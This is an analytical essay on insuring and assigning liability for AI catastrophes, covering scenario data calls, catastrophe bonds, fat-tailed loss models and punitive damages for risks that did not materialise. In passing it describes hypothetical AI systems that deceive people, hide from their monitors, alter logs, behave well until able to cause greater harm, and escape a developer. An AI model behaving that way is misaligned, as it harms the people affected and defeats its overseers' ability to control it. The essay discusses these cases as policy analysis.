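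In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed story. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks an AI system for a nerve agent that is cheap to make from ordinary ingredients, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through New York subway cars. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their estimates to its running total, publishes the result and writes another story.

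To combine the estimates, the paper uses a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss over a period is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of disasters, which is random, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters arrive at an average rate of λ a year and cost ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. A disaster that costs $200 billion and has a rate of one in a hundred years therefore adds $2 billion a year. Actual losses would vary wildly around that average, with a standard deviation of $20 billion a year, because most years would cost nothing and a few would cost $200 billion.

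The full model also has a term for harm that builds up gradually, but the scenario exercise omits it by design. A data call would therefore miss slow harms like those that led to many claims on the black lung fund.

### What the mathematics proves

The paper compares two estimates of the yearly loss. One adds up λξ for every disaster that people have observed or imagined. The other comes from an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. The paper proves that this analyst's estimate is lower by (1 − π)λξ for each imagined risk. If the underwriters put the imagined risks at $4 billion a year in total and the analyst notices a quarter of them, the analyst's estimate is $3 billion too low. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year.

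Another result is that if an analyst gradually gets better at noticing imagined risks without any formal exercise, writing scenarios helps most in the early rounds. It helps less if the analyst was fairly perceptive to begin with.

These proofs measure the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Suppose the true figure for those imagined risks is $0.5 billion a year. The underwriters' $4 billion is $3.5 billion too high, while the analyst's $1 billion is only $0.5 billion too high. Under the formula, the analyst would still be $3 billion too low. So the proofs show that leaving out a positive number makes a total smaller, but not whether that number was accurate. Carpenter and colleagues admit that without a real catastrophe there is no "reality check" on the underwriters' loss estimates. They allow for errors in those estimates but assume that the errors average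 out to zero.

The model also simplifies by assuming that the average loss is finite, that nobody overlooks a scenario, and that disasters arrive independently, although one new hacking technique could set off a string of attacks. The paper acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It also warns that a misaligned AI system might read the published scenarios and do something that isn't in them, a problem terrorism insurers don't have. It therefore suggests keeping some scenarios secret.

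Carpenter and his co-authors also address the worry that imagining disasters will make everyone panic. One group would write the stories and another would estimate the odds, so sceptical underwriters could give a lurid story a probability close to zero. This is a sensible safeguard against basing policy on a frightening story alone. But underwriters develop their judgement by losing money when they are wrong, and an insurer that fills in a form about an imaginary event loses nothing if its answer is poor.

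### Damage is easier to estimate than probability

In its data call, the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost but not how likely one is, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of this plan. An AI version that copied it would produce estimates of ξ but not of λ, and setting a yearly levy requires both.

Detailed scenarios make damage easier to estimate, because an insurer can look up the buildings near a set of coordinates, but they make probability harder to use. The chance that terrorists will blow up that particular plane over Ashburn on that Tuesday is practically zero, so multiplying it by $14.6 billion gives almost nothing. To set a price, underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any similar attack, and somebody would have to decide which attacks count as similar. If the next scenario is a similar attack in Dallas, the two groups overlap, and adding their probabilities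 counts some attacks twice.

Cyber insurance gives some idea of how well insurers can handle a new digital risk. It has existed for more than two decades, and insurers have learned to adjust to ransomware because it produces a steady stream of claims. But they are still wary of a single attack that hits thousands of customers at once, and some policies exclude such attacks. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) argues that private reinsurers can't solve this problem and that the terrorism programme wasn't designed for cyber risk. It wants a separate federal reinsurance programme.

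Cyber insurers have probability estimates for extreme events. U.S. Treasury staff have used a commercial tool that simulates attacks thousands of times and estimates the size of losses expected only once in 1,000 years. No record of cyber losses goes back that far, so the figure depends on the modellers' assumptions. It may be the best available guess, but a levy based on it would depend on the same assumptions.

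Insurers have already filed thousands of AI exclusions, which also create a problem for the damage estimates. An insurer that has excluded AI from all its policies could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it nothing, even if the disaster ruined half its customers. The terrorism programme avoids much of this problem by requiring insurers to offer the cover. A data call for AI would need a similar rule, or it would have to include uninsured losses, which insurers know much less about.

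Asking other experts for the probability doesn't settle it either. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put the chance at about 2%. A levy in proportion to the risk would have been nearly six times as high under the specialists' figure. Surveys can reward honest answers, but the two groups discussed their reasons for months without agreeing. Both may have changed their minds since then.

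In their essay on a data call for AI, Carpenter and colleagues reply that many experts thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. That market has a federal guarantee behind it, however, and very few claims to test its prices. Their argument about cost is more persuasive. The terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, so an AI version would be worth trying even if it only turned up a few weaknesses that someone could fix. In the subway story, for instance, an AI developer could watch for requests like the terrorist's and alert the police before anyone made the poison, even without knowing how likely the attack was.

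A regulator could also use the damage estimates without waiting for agreement on probabilities. It might choose a scenario, such as an AI agent disabling a large cloud provider for a week, and require each developer to hold enough money or insurance to pay for the damage. Someone would still have to pick plausible scenarios, but the amount required would not depend on how likely they were. If the scenario would cause $15 billion in damage, each developer would have to hold $15 billion, whether the event was expected once in a hundred years or once in a thousand. A yearly levy for the same scenario would be $150 million at the first rate and $15 million at the second.

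## AI catastrophe bonds and the size a fund would need

American terrorism insurance relies on the government to share the losses from large attacks. Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes can instead pass some of their risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI disasters. Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, and Gabriel Weil is a law professor. The bonds would start with less than $500 million of cover. Whether that is useful depends on how common enormous AI disasters are compared with merely large ones.

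### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose an insurer wants protection against a Florida hurricane. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells investors $100 million of three-year bonds and puts the money into safe assets such as government debt. Each year the insurer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no qualifying hurricane strikes during the three years, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the insurer uses some or all of the money to pay claims.

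With a catastrophe bond, the money is in place before the disaster, so victims don't have to rely on the responsible company staying solvent, as they did with BP.

Insurers have a lot of catastrophe risk to pass on to investors. Henry and North (2025) put insured losses from natural catastrophes at $107 billion in 2025, the sixth year in a row above $100 billion. Investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. They held a record $136 billion of these bonds and similar securities in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Hedge fund money is reshaping a 180-year-old insurance model*.

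The insurer Beazley extended catastrophe bonds to cyberattacks in January 2023 with a $45 million bond for events costing more than $300 million. InformationWeek's *What Does a New, $45M Cyber Catastrophe Bond Mean for the Cyber* quotes a lawyer who pointed out that the market had no standard definition of a cyber catastrophe. Insurers have also considered bonds of up to $1 billion for AI data centres. Singh, in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre*, reports that these would mainly cover natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes. They would insure the data centres but would not compensate people harmed by the AI models running in them.

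### What Reti and Weil propose

In Reti and Weil's version, frontier developers would take the insurer's place and pay the coupon. If an AI catastrophe occurred, the investors' money would go towards the damages. Developers might buy this cover voluntarily because they already face lawsuits, or regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence.

Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices. Independent assessors would score those practices in a Catastrophic Risk Index, and a better score would mean a lower surcharge. If the index worked, the charge would reward careful companies, which Superfund's tax on barrels of oil and the coal tax never did. The index has not been built, but Reti and Weil think it could build on the work of groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

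A bond also needs a trigger, the condition that makes investors lose their money. Reti and Weil consider three:

- *A court award.* The bond pays when a court orders the developer to pay damages. This is accurate but slow.
- *A measurable event.* The bond pays when, for example, an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This is quick, but somebody has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
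- *Industry-wide losses.* The bond pays when total losses from AI pass a set level. Nobody has to work out which company was at fault, but a careless developer shares the cost of its failures with everyone else.

Another proposal is to move the money into escrow when a measurable event occurs and pay it out only after a court confirms liability.

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a related scheme that covers today's AI systems but not existential threats. Under this scheme too, a developer with riskier systems would have to offer investors a higher return.

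### What $50 million a year buys

To attract investors, a catastrophe bond has to pay them well above what they expect to lose. Reti and Weil assume that holders of an AI bond would lose 2% of their money in an average year. If the bond pays out all or nothing, that means a one-in-fifty chance of a payout each year. The coupon is that expected loss plus the expected loss times a "risk multiple". The multiple has historically been about 2 to 5, and Reti and Weil use 4 to 6 for AI because nobody has a record of past losses to work from. This gives a yearly coupon of

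2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the investors' money.

They then suppose that five developers each pay about $10 million a year. If a year of cover costs 10% to 14% of the amount covered, the combined $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. They describe this as a floor and hope the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same prices, that much cover would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year.

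Reti and Weil admit that the true probability is highly uncertain, and the result depends heavily on it. If investors expected to lose 4% a year instead of 2%, the same $50 million would buy half as much cover. The $10 million contribution is also arbitrary and looks low, at about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Even the smaller bond would add a lot to the insurance developers can buy today. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers a policy with a $50 million limit for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, told The Wall Street Journal, the article's source, that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody sells it.

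The amounts are small compared with the cost of a real disaster, though. A $500 million bond would pay about 3% of the $14.6 billion loss in the Treasury's Ashburn scenario and less than 1% of BP's bill for Deepwater Horizon. $5 billion in bonds could pay about a third of the Ashburn loss.

### How rare disasters set the size of a fund

To choose a sensible target, a fund's designers need to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A Pareto distribution is a simple way to describe this. The chance that a disaster costs more than x is

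(m/x)^a

where m is the smallest loss that counts as a disaster and the exponent a controls the tail. Let m be $1 billion. If a is 2, a disaster ten times as large is 100 times as rare. If a is 1.2, it is only about 16 times as rare, so the tail is fatter. The average disaster costs am/(a − 1), or $2 billion in the thinner-tailed case and $6 billion in the fatter-tailed one.

Now suppose a fund pays each loss up to a limit F, which is at least m. Adding up everything above F and dividing by the average loss gives the share of the expected loss that the fund leaves unpaid:

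(F/m)^(1−a) / a

For a $20 billion fund, the unpaid share is 2.5% if a is 2 and about 46% if a is 1.2. The table shows the share the fund pays, assuming it is full when each disaster strikes.

| Fund | Share paid if a = 2 | Share paid if a = 1.5 | Share paid if a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| $5 billion | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| $20 billion | 97.5% | 85% | 54% |
| $1 trillion | 99.95% | 98% | 79% |
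| *Fund needed to pay 90%* | *$5 billion* | *$44 billion* | *$40 trillion* |

So a fund of $5 billion, the top of Reti and Weil's range, would be about the right size in the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, the average disaster costs only three times as much, but the fund would have to be 8,000 times as large to pay the same share.

It would take many disasters to learn which column is correct. An estimate of a from n disasters has a standard error of roughly a/√n. Suppose the world had seen twenty AI disasters costing at least $1 billion each, and the best estimate of a was 1.5. The 95% range would still run from about 0.8 to 2.2. If a were 2.2, a fund of $3.5 billion would pay 90% of the expected loss.

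At the bottom of that range, no fund would be large enough. When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite and the formula for the unpaid share no longer applies. If a is exactly 1, the slice of losses between $1 billion and $10 billion adds $2.3 billion to the expected cost of a disaster, and each tenfold step after that adds another $2.3 billion, without end. If a is below 1, each step adds more than the one before. Any finite fund then covers a vanishing share of the total. A regulator who based a levy on the average of past losses would see that average jump with each new record loss.

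### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, found a related infinity while studying climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An extra unit is worth more to people who have less. In a standard formula its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. With η at 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1% of today's level.
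2. Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve. If we know how wide the curve is, extreme collapses are so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit is finite.
3. In practice we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. The true curve might be much wider than it looks, and allowing for this gives the combined distribution fatter tails.
4. In those fatter tails, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the probability of the collapse shrinks. The average value is therefore infinite, however many observations we have, as long as the number is finite.

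To avoid an infinite answer, Weitzman assumed that consumption could not fall below a minimum level. His "dismal theorem" shows that the answer grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. He linked the minimum to the value people place on avoiding death. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. He thought the value for the survival of civilisation was presumably much higher, but nobody knows what it is.

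The Pareto example averages losses in dollars, so the average is infinite only when a is 1 or less. Weitzman's calculation gives extra weight to losses that leave people very poor, so its average can be infinite even with less extreme tails.

### Nordhaus's objections

The climate economist William Nordhaus objected that the dismal theorem holds only under narrow conditions. He made the case in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and developed it in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

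One objection is that the standard formula leads to absurd conclusions about total ruin. Suppose we could spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under the formula, we should do so even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

Nordhaus also argued that the tails of actual disasters aren't fat enough for the theorem to apply. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found Pareto exponents mostly between 3.7 and 4.5, but about 2.4 for the worst collapses. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

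That threshold seems to be too high by one, because his formula and his data define the exponent differently. With matching definitions, η would have to be at least as large as the exponent. An η of 2 is still well below the exponent for ordinary collapses, but it is close to the exponent for the worst ones. These collapses are also an imperfect guide to AI, because when one country's economy collapsed, most of the world could still trade with it and send aid.

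His most practical objection is that an infinite expected loss doesn't help us decide what to do. If no policy could stop the largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect our choice, however bad they would be. For AI, this means a huge expected loss doesn't by itself justify a huge fund. The money could do more good if spent on making the disaster less likely.

Nordhaus still thought that extreme events deserved careful attention, and in 2010 he already included "robotic enslavement" in his list of exotic examples.

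### Real losses have a limit, but where?

One objection to both infinities is that humanity can't lose more than everything it has. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that nobody would really pay an infinite amount, and that economists can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail. But he argued that the answer then depends on how they cut it off, and that they have little basis for deciding how.

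The Pareto example shows how much this matters for a fund. Suppose a is 1.2 and every loss above some maximum counts as equal to that maximum.

| Largest possible loss | Fund needed to pay 90% of the expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| No limit | $40 trillion |

If a is 2, the required fund is about $5 billion in every row. As the critics say, a limit on losses makes the calculation workable, but when the tail is fat, choosing a different limit can make the required fund twelve times as large.

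Nordhaus makes the stronger case about how widely the theorem applies, and Weitzman about what happens when someone tries to calculate an exact figure. In a symposium that also included Nordhaus, Weitzman (2011) said he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical form he had given them.

Weitzman also identified a solution: limiting exposure in advance. Holders of a catastrophe bond can lose only what they invested. A $500 million bond therefore has a finite price even if the expected cost of the disaster is infinite, because someone else bears any losses above $500 million. This cap makes the bond much easier to sell than full cover, but it also means that a successful sale is little evidence that anyone could insure the rest.

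### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose a total of $100 million in a typical year. A fund that can pay $200 million a year would run short less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and it has a 1% chance a year of failing for everyone at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but it now comes as a single $10 billion loss about once a century, and the fund can pay only 2% of it.

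AI is closer to the second case, because many businesses rely on a few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once would be harder for them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, who thinks insurers can handle some AI errors with clear causes and limited losses, but that failures across many organisations are much harder to insure. He expects that capital-market tools, which include catastrophe bonds, could become more important.

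A bond leaves the correlation in place and adds a link to the stock market. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower AI share prices. A pension fund that owns many technology shares would then lose money on both investments, so it would demand a higher coupon. If investors asked for 25% a year instead of 10% to 14%, $50 million would buy only $200 million of cover.

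A fall in share prices doesn't shrink the bond once investors have paid in, provided the vehicle kept their money in government debt rather than AI shares. The larger effect is on the developer, whose own ability to pay victims would fall with its share price. If the disaster had used up the bond, the developer would also need to buy new cover from frightened investors while its revenue was falling. Other models might share the flaw that caused the disaster, so a second disaster could follow before anyone had replaced the money.

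Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares while collecting the bond's coupon. This would help if share prices fell when the bond paid out. But the bet could lose money for years while AI shares rose, and investors would want compensation for that risk too. The bet also works only if whoever takes the other side can still pay after a crash.

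### What a small bond could still do

A bond far too small to pay for a catastrophe might still be worth having, because it would put a price on the risk. Bondholders could lose everything they invested, unlike underwriters answering a data call, so they would have good reason to read the safety reports closely and ask difficult questions.

The price would be hard to interpret, though. A coupon of 12% could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want a risk multiple of 5, or that they expect to lose 4% and want a multiple of 2. Both multiples are within the historical range. Even if a regulator could separate the expected loss from the risk multiple, the price would reflect only the chance of reaching the trigger, since a bondholder loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

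Selling two bonds with different triggers could help estimate the tail exponent, a, which is lower when extreme losses are more likely. Suppose one bond pays when losses pass $1 billion and the other when they pass $20 billion. If a is 2, only one in 400 of the disasters that trigger the first bond would also trigger the second. If a is 1.2, about one in 36 would. The difference between the two prices would show roughly how fat investors think the tail is, although this would still be their opinion.

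Investor.bg's *Как хедж фондовете прекрояват 180-годишен застрахователен модел* cites a warning from the investment firm Twelve Securis that an attractive return may come from mispricing when investors don't understand how risks are connected.

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale of AI catastrophe bonds would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse to buy because they found the bonds' trigger vague or already owned too many AI shares, so a regulator would have to ask them why before drawing any conclusion.

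The direct reward for safety would be small at first. If $500 million of cover were split equally, each developer would have $100 million. Moving from the highest coupon to the lowest would save a developer $4 million a year, which is unlikely to change how a company with tens of billions of dollars of revenue trains its models. At $5 billion of cover, the saving would be $40 million a year, enough to pay for a decent safety team but a small fraction of the $3 billion safety measure in the earlier example of a judgment-proof company.

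The inspections may be worth more than the discount. According to the Hindustan Times article, even a policy covering far less than the potential loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to take some of it. Insurers often run simulations to see how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an informal audit. Reti and Weil's bonds would require developers to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits, and regulators could also use the results.

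Coverage could also make developers less careful, because someone else would pay for part of the damage. LawAI, a research institute, accepts this danger but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when companies already had too little reason to be careful. Frontier developers have too little reason to guard against losses larger than their assets. A bond could limit the danger by leaving the developer to pay the first part of any loss.

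### Triggers after a serious disaster

One reader of Reti and Weil's article objected that in the catastrophes people worry about, "there will be no courts, no measurement, no industry." That is true of the very worst cases, but a less extreme disaster might close the courts for a month while banks kept working, or the other way round. Whether victims got paid would then depend on which institutions were needed to trigger the payout.

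A bond that pays only after a court award would work poorly even if the courts were still functioning. The gross negligence ruling against BP took more than four years, and catastrophe bonds usually last about three, so the contract would have to hold investors' money until the case ended. Trout also expects that few parties, if any, could be held accountable after an uninsurable AI catastrophe, in which case the award might never come.

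An event can trigger a catastrophe bond's payout without a court ruling if someone independent can measure it. A cloud outage lasting more than 24 hours would make a good trigger, because thousands of customers would notice. Reti and Weil's example of an AI system gaining resources is much harder to check, for instance if the AI controlled money held in a person's name. The best evidence might then be the developer's own logs, which a system capable of taking the money might also be able to change.

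A bond with a looser trigger definition would pay out too often. Rogue AI agents have already hacked into websites, according to Hindustan Times, so if the trigger covered any break-in by an AI agent, investors could have lost their money without a catastrophe.

An industry-wide trigger depends on insurers or officials who can collect claims, add them up and agree on which losses AI caused. This work would be slow after a large cyberattack and might stop if the attack destroyed the records.

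The escrow arrangement would move the money quickly, but the money could stay in escrow if the courts were closed. A contract could instead send the money to a named relief agency after 30 days unless a court had intervened. Investors would then want a higher coupon, since a false alarm could cost them their money.

Someone must also be able to sell the government debt and send the cash. The New York Stock Exchange stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of September 2001, and a closure that short would only delay payments. If power and payment systems failed for weeks, people would need food and fuel long before the money reached them, and $500 million in an account wouldn't increase the supply of either.

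No trigger would help with the very worst outcomes, such as human extinction. Even a well-designed market would leave them out of the bond's price, because investors would have little reason to charge for outcomes that would make their money worthless whether or not they had bought the bond.

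## Liability for AI harms that no payment can repair

A catastrophe bond or a government backstop can get money to victims after a disaster. For the worst AI disasters, the money could arrive promptly and in full and still repair very little. Payment can fail for four reasons:

- *The victims are dead.* A terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills a million people. A fund can support their families, but it can't compensate the people who lost the most.
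- *The loss has no substitute.* A small group uses AI systems to seize power, and a country permanently loses the ability to choose its government. Nobody sells a replacement.
- *The damage keeps spreading.* A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and criminals use them to build a hacking program that copies itself. Paying this month's victims does nothing to protect next month's.
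- *No payer or court remains.* An AI system escapes human control, and people either die out or lose control of their courts and banks.

### A price for a million deaths

American regulators use a dollar figure for each death prevented, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that figure, a million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, a little under half of what the American economy produces in a year. The money Anthropic had available in late 2026, including the proceeds of its share sale, would cover 1.6% of the $14.2 trillion.

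The department's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases the figure on what people will pay to reduce a risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death among them. This method is sensible for deciding whether a road needs a crash barrier, but the figure isn't the price at which anyone would agree to die, and courts don't use it to set awards. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, told Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that court awards tend to be somewhat lower. This is mainly because tort law, the law of civil wrongs, doesn't count what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

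Multiplying the figure for one death by a million also treats each death as a separate loss. A million deaths in one month could close hospitals and halt food deliveries, which would kill more people. The $14.2 trillion total leaves out that damage, so it is better treated as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the total harm.

### A penalty nobody can collect

The judgment-proof problem implies that a penalty nobody can collect changes no decision. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer with $5 billion of assets that runs a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three sets of safety measures. The last two columns add the cost of the measures to the expected damage. One counts only the damage the developer could pay for, and the other counts all of it.

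| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Total cost to the developer | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues that negligence law would work better because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability. He is right about the advanced measures. If a court would accept them as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on them and face no threat of damages, so its total cost would be less than $60 million.

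Ramakrishnan's own figures contradict his claim that negligence law would also encourage the comprehensive measures. The developer's expected damages are at most $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so no compensation rule could make it worth spending $200 million to avoid them.

### When waiting is worth the cost

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it can be better to delay a step that nobody can undo. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still flood it next year, but it can't reverse the flooding. Waiting therefore has extra value if people may learn something in the meantime.

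Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring $10 billion of benefits, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause $800 billion of damage. Publishing now is worth $2 billion on average. Now suppose that waiting a year would cost $1 billion of the benefits, and that testing during that year would reveal any such flaw. There is then a 99% chance that the developer publishes a safe model and the world gains $9 billion, and a 1% chance that it finds the flaw and cancels the release. Waiting is therefore worth about $8.9 billion on average.

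This gain comes entirely from what the tests reveal. If they could never find the flaw, waiting would be worth only $1 billion, less than publishing at once. With these numbers, the delay is justified only if the tests have at least a 13% chance of catching the flaw.

The case for waiting is weaker if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If a model would help scientists find a cancer drug a year sooner, no payment can help the patients who die during that year. And a rival may publish a similar model while the careful developer is still testing.

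Weil told Filan that a company facing a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to understand its model. But a company has too little reason to wait if it will never have to pay for the catastrophe.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil's solution is to make the company pay for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it, an idea he first set out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for what the victim lost.

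In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. The drug injures 100 people, who each lose $100,000. A jury decides that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the victims as punitive damages, so each gets $20 million as well as the $100,000.

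The example works only if an accident like the drug trial was certain to happen. When companies might get away without one, the award has to be larger. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is $100 million in expectation. If there is a 1% chance of a warning incident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the award must be $10 billion, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. In general the award is

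pL/q

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and q is the chance of the warning incident. Weil accounted for this in the interview with Filan, where he proposed spreading the charge for the catastrophe across the smaller cases that courts can handle.

The plan therefore depends on q/p, the number of warning incidents per catastrophe. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares ratios of 1,000 and 10. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, so the last column of this table caps what a court could collect at that amount.

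| Warning incidents per catastrophe | Award needed for a $10 trillion loss | Largest loss the plan can fully charge for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| 100 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

AI developers can't buy anywhere near $10 billion of insurance today, and some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages at all. The largest developers could pay $10 billion themselves, but none could pay an award large enough to account for human extinction. At $14.2 million a person, eight billion deaths come to about $114,000 trillion, so even with 1,000 warning incidents per catastrophe, the award for each incident would have to be $114 trillion. Still, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion would give a developer far more reason to be careful than damages that could never be collected.

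### What the Constitution allows

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that plaintiffs could rarely prove either after an AI accident. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed the victim's loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable. In the drug trial, Weil wants the company to pay $2 billion, which is 200 times the victims' combined loss of $10 million. Nine times that loss is $90 million, less than 5% of what he wants the company to pay.

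In 1993 the US Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award over an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. The ruling gives some support to making AI developers pay for harms they risked but did not cause. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the harm it risked was in the millions of dollars, so the ruling falls far short of letting a jury award damages for a hypothetical $10 trillion loss.

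Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his plan. In the 1990s, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made the simpler argument that if only one wrongdoer in four has to pay, damages should be four times the loss. Courts didn't follow their advice, and Weil told Filan that he is less prestigious than they are. He has more hope for state legislatures, which could drop the malice requirement. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which he thinks might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. But a state statute can't override the Constitution, so a court could still strike down an award for being too large a multiple of the loss.

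### Disasters without a warning

The plan also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller accidents first. A system that understood its situation might behave well until it could cause much greater harm, and the first lawsuit would then come too late to prevent that harm.

Weil admits this is a weakness. His best reply is that no accident has to happen, as long as developers expect that one probably would. Even if one system would never give a warning, a slightly different version might, and the developer can't be sure which it has built. Some warnings do occur. Ramakrishnan notes that a misaligned model has already escaped from a frontier developer and caused trouble outside, the first known case of its kind. But one case isn't enough to tell whether there are closer to 1,000 warnings per catastrophe or 10.

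Developers could also learn to prevent the accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would reserve the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would award large damages when a system deceives its monitor, as in the drug trial, but not when it gives bad tax advice.

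### Trout's criticisms

Trout objects to Weil's plan and prefers a fee that developers pay before any harm occurs. He raises the constitutional problem and adds that the change would unsettle all of tort law. He doubts that courts will find small accidents that reliably correlate with catastrophic risk, and he expects their estimates of that risk to be haphazard. Because this would give companies such an unclear signal, he suspects they would gain more from hiring good lawyers than from improving safety.

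Weil has answered similar objections from other critics by pointing out that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on an estimate of its size. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, but a jury can study a real failure. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of warning signs and a fixed formula that raises the damages for each one present. Weil finds the formula arbitrary, since many of the signs are matters of degree. He told Filan that juries don't have to be precise, and that companies will expect to pay roughly the right amount as long as juries aren't biased in one direction.

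That last argument fails when a company can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $10 billion, but nine juries in ten award $1 billion and the tenth awards $91 billion. The average award is still $10 billion, but a company with $20 billion would expect to pay only $2.9 billion, because it could pay only $20 billion of the $91 billion. Trout's point about lawyers is also strong. A legal team that persuaded a jury to award $5 billion instead of $10 billion would save the company many times its fee without making the next model any safer.

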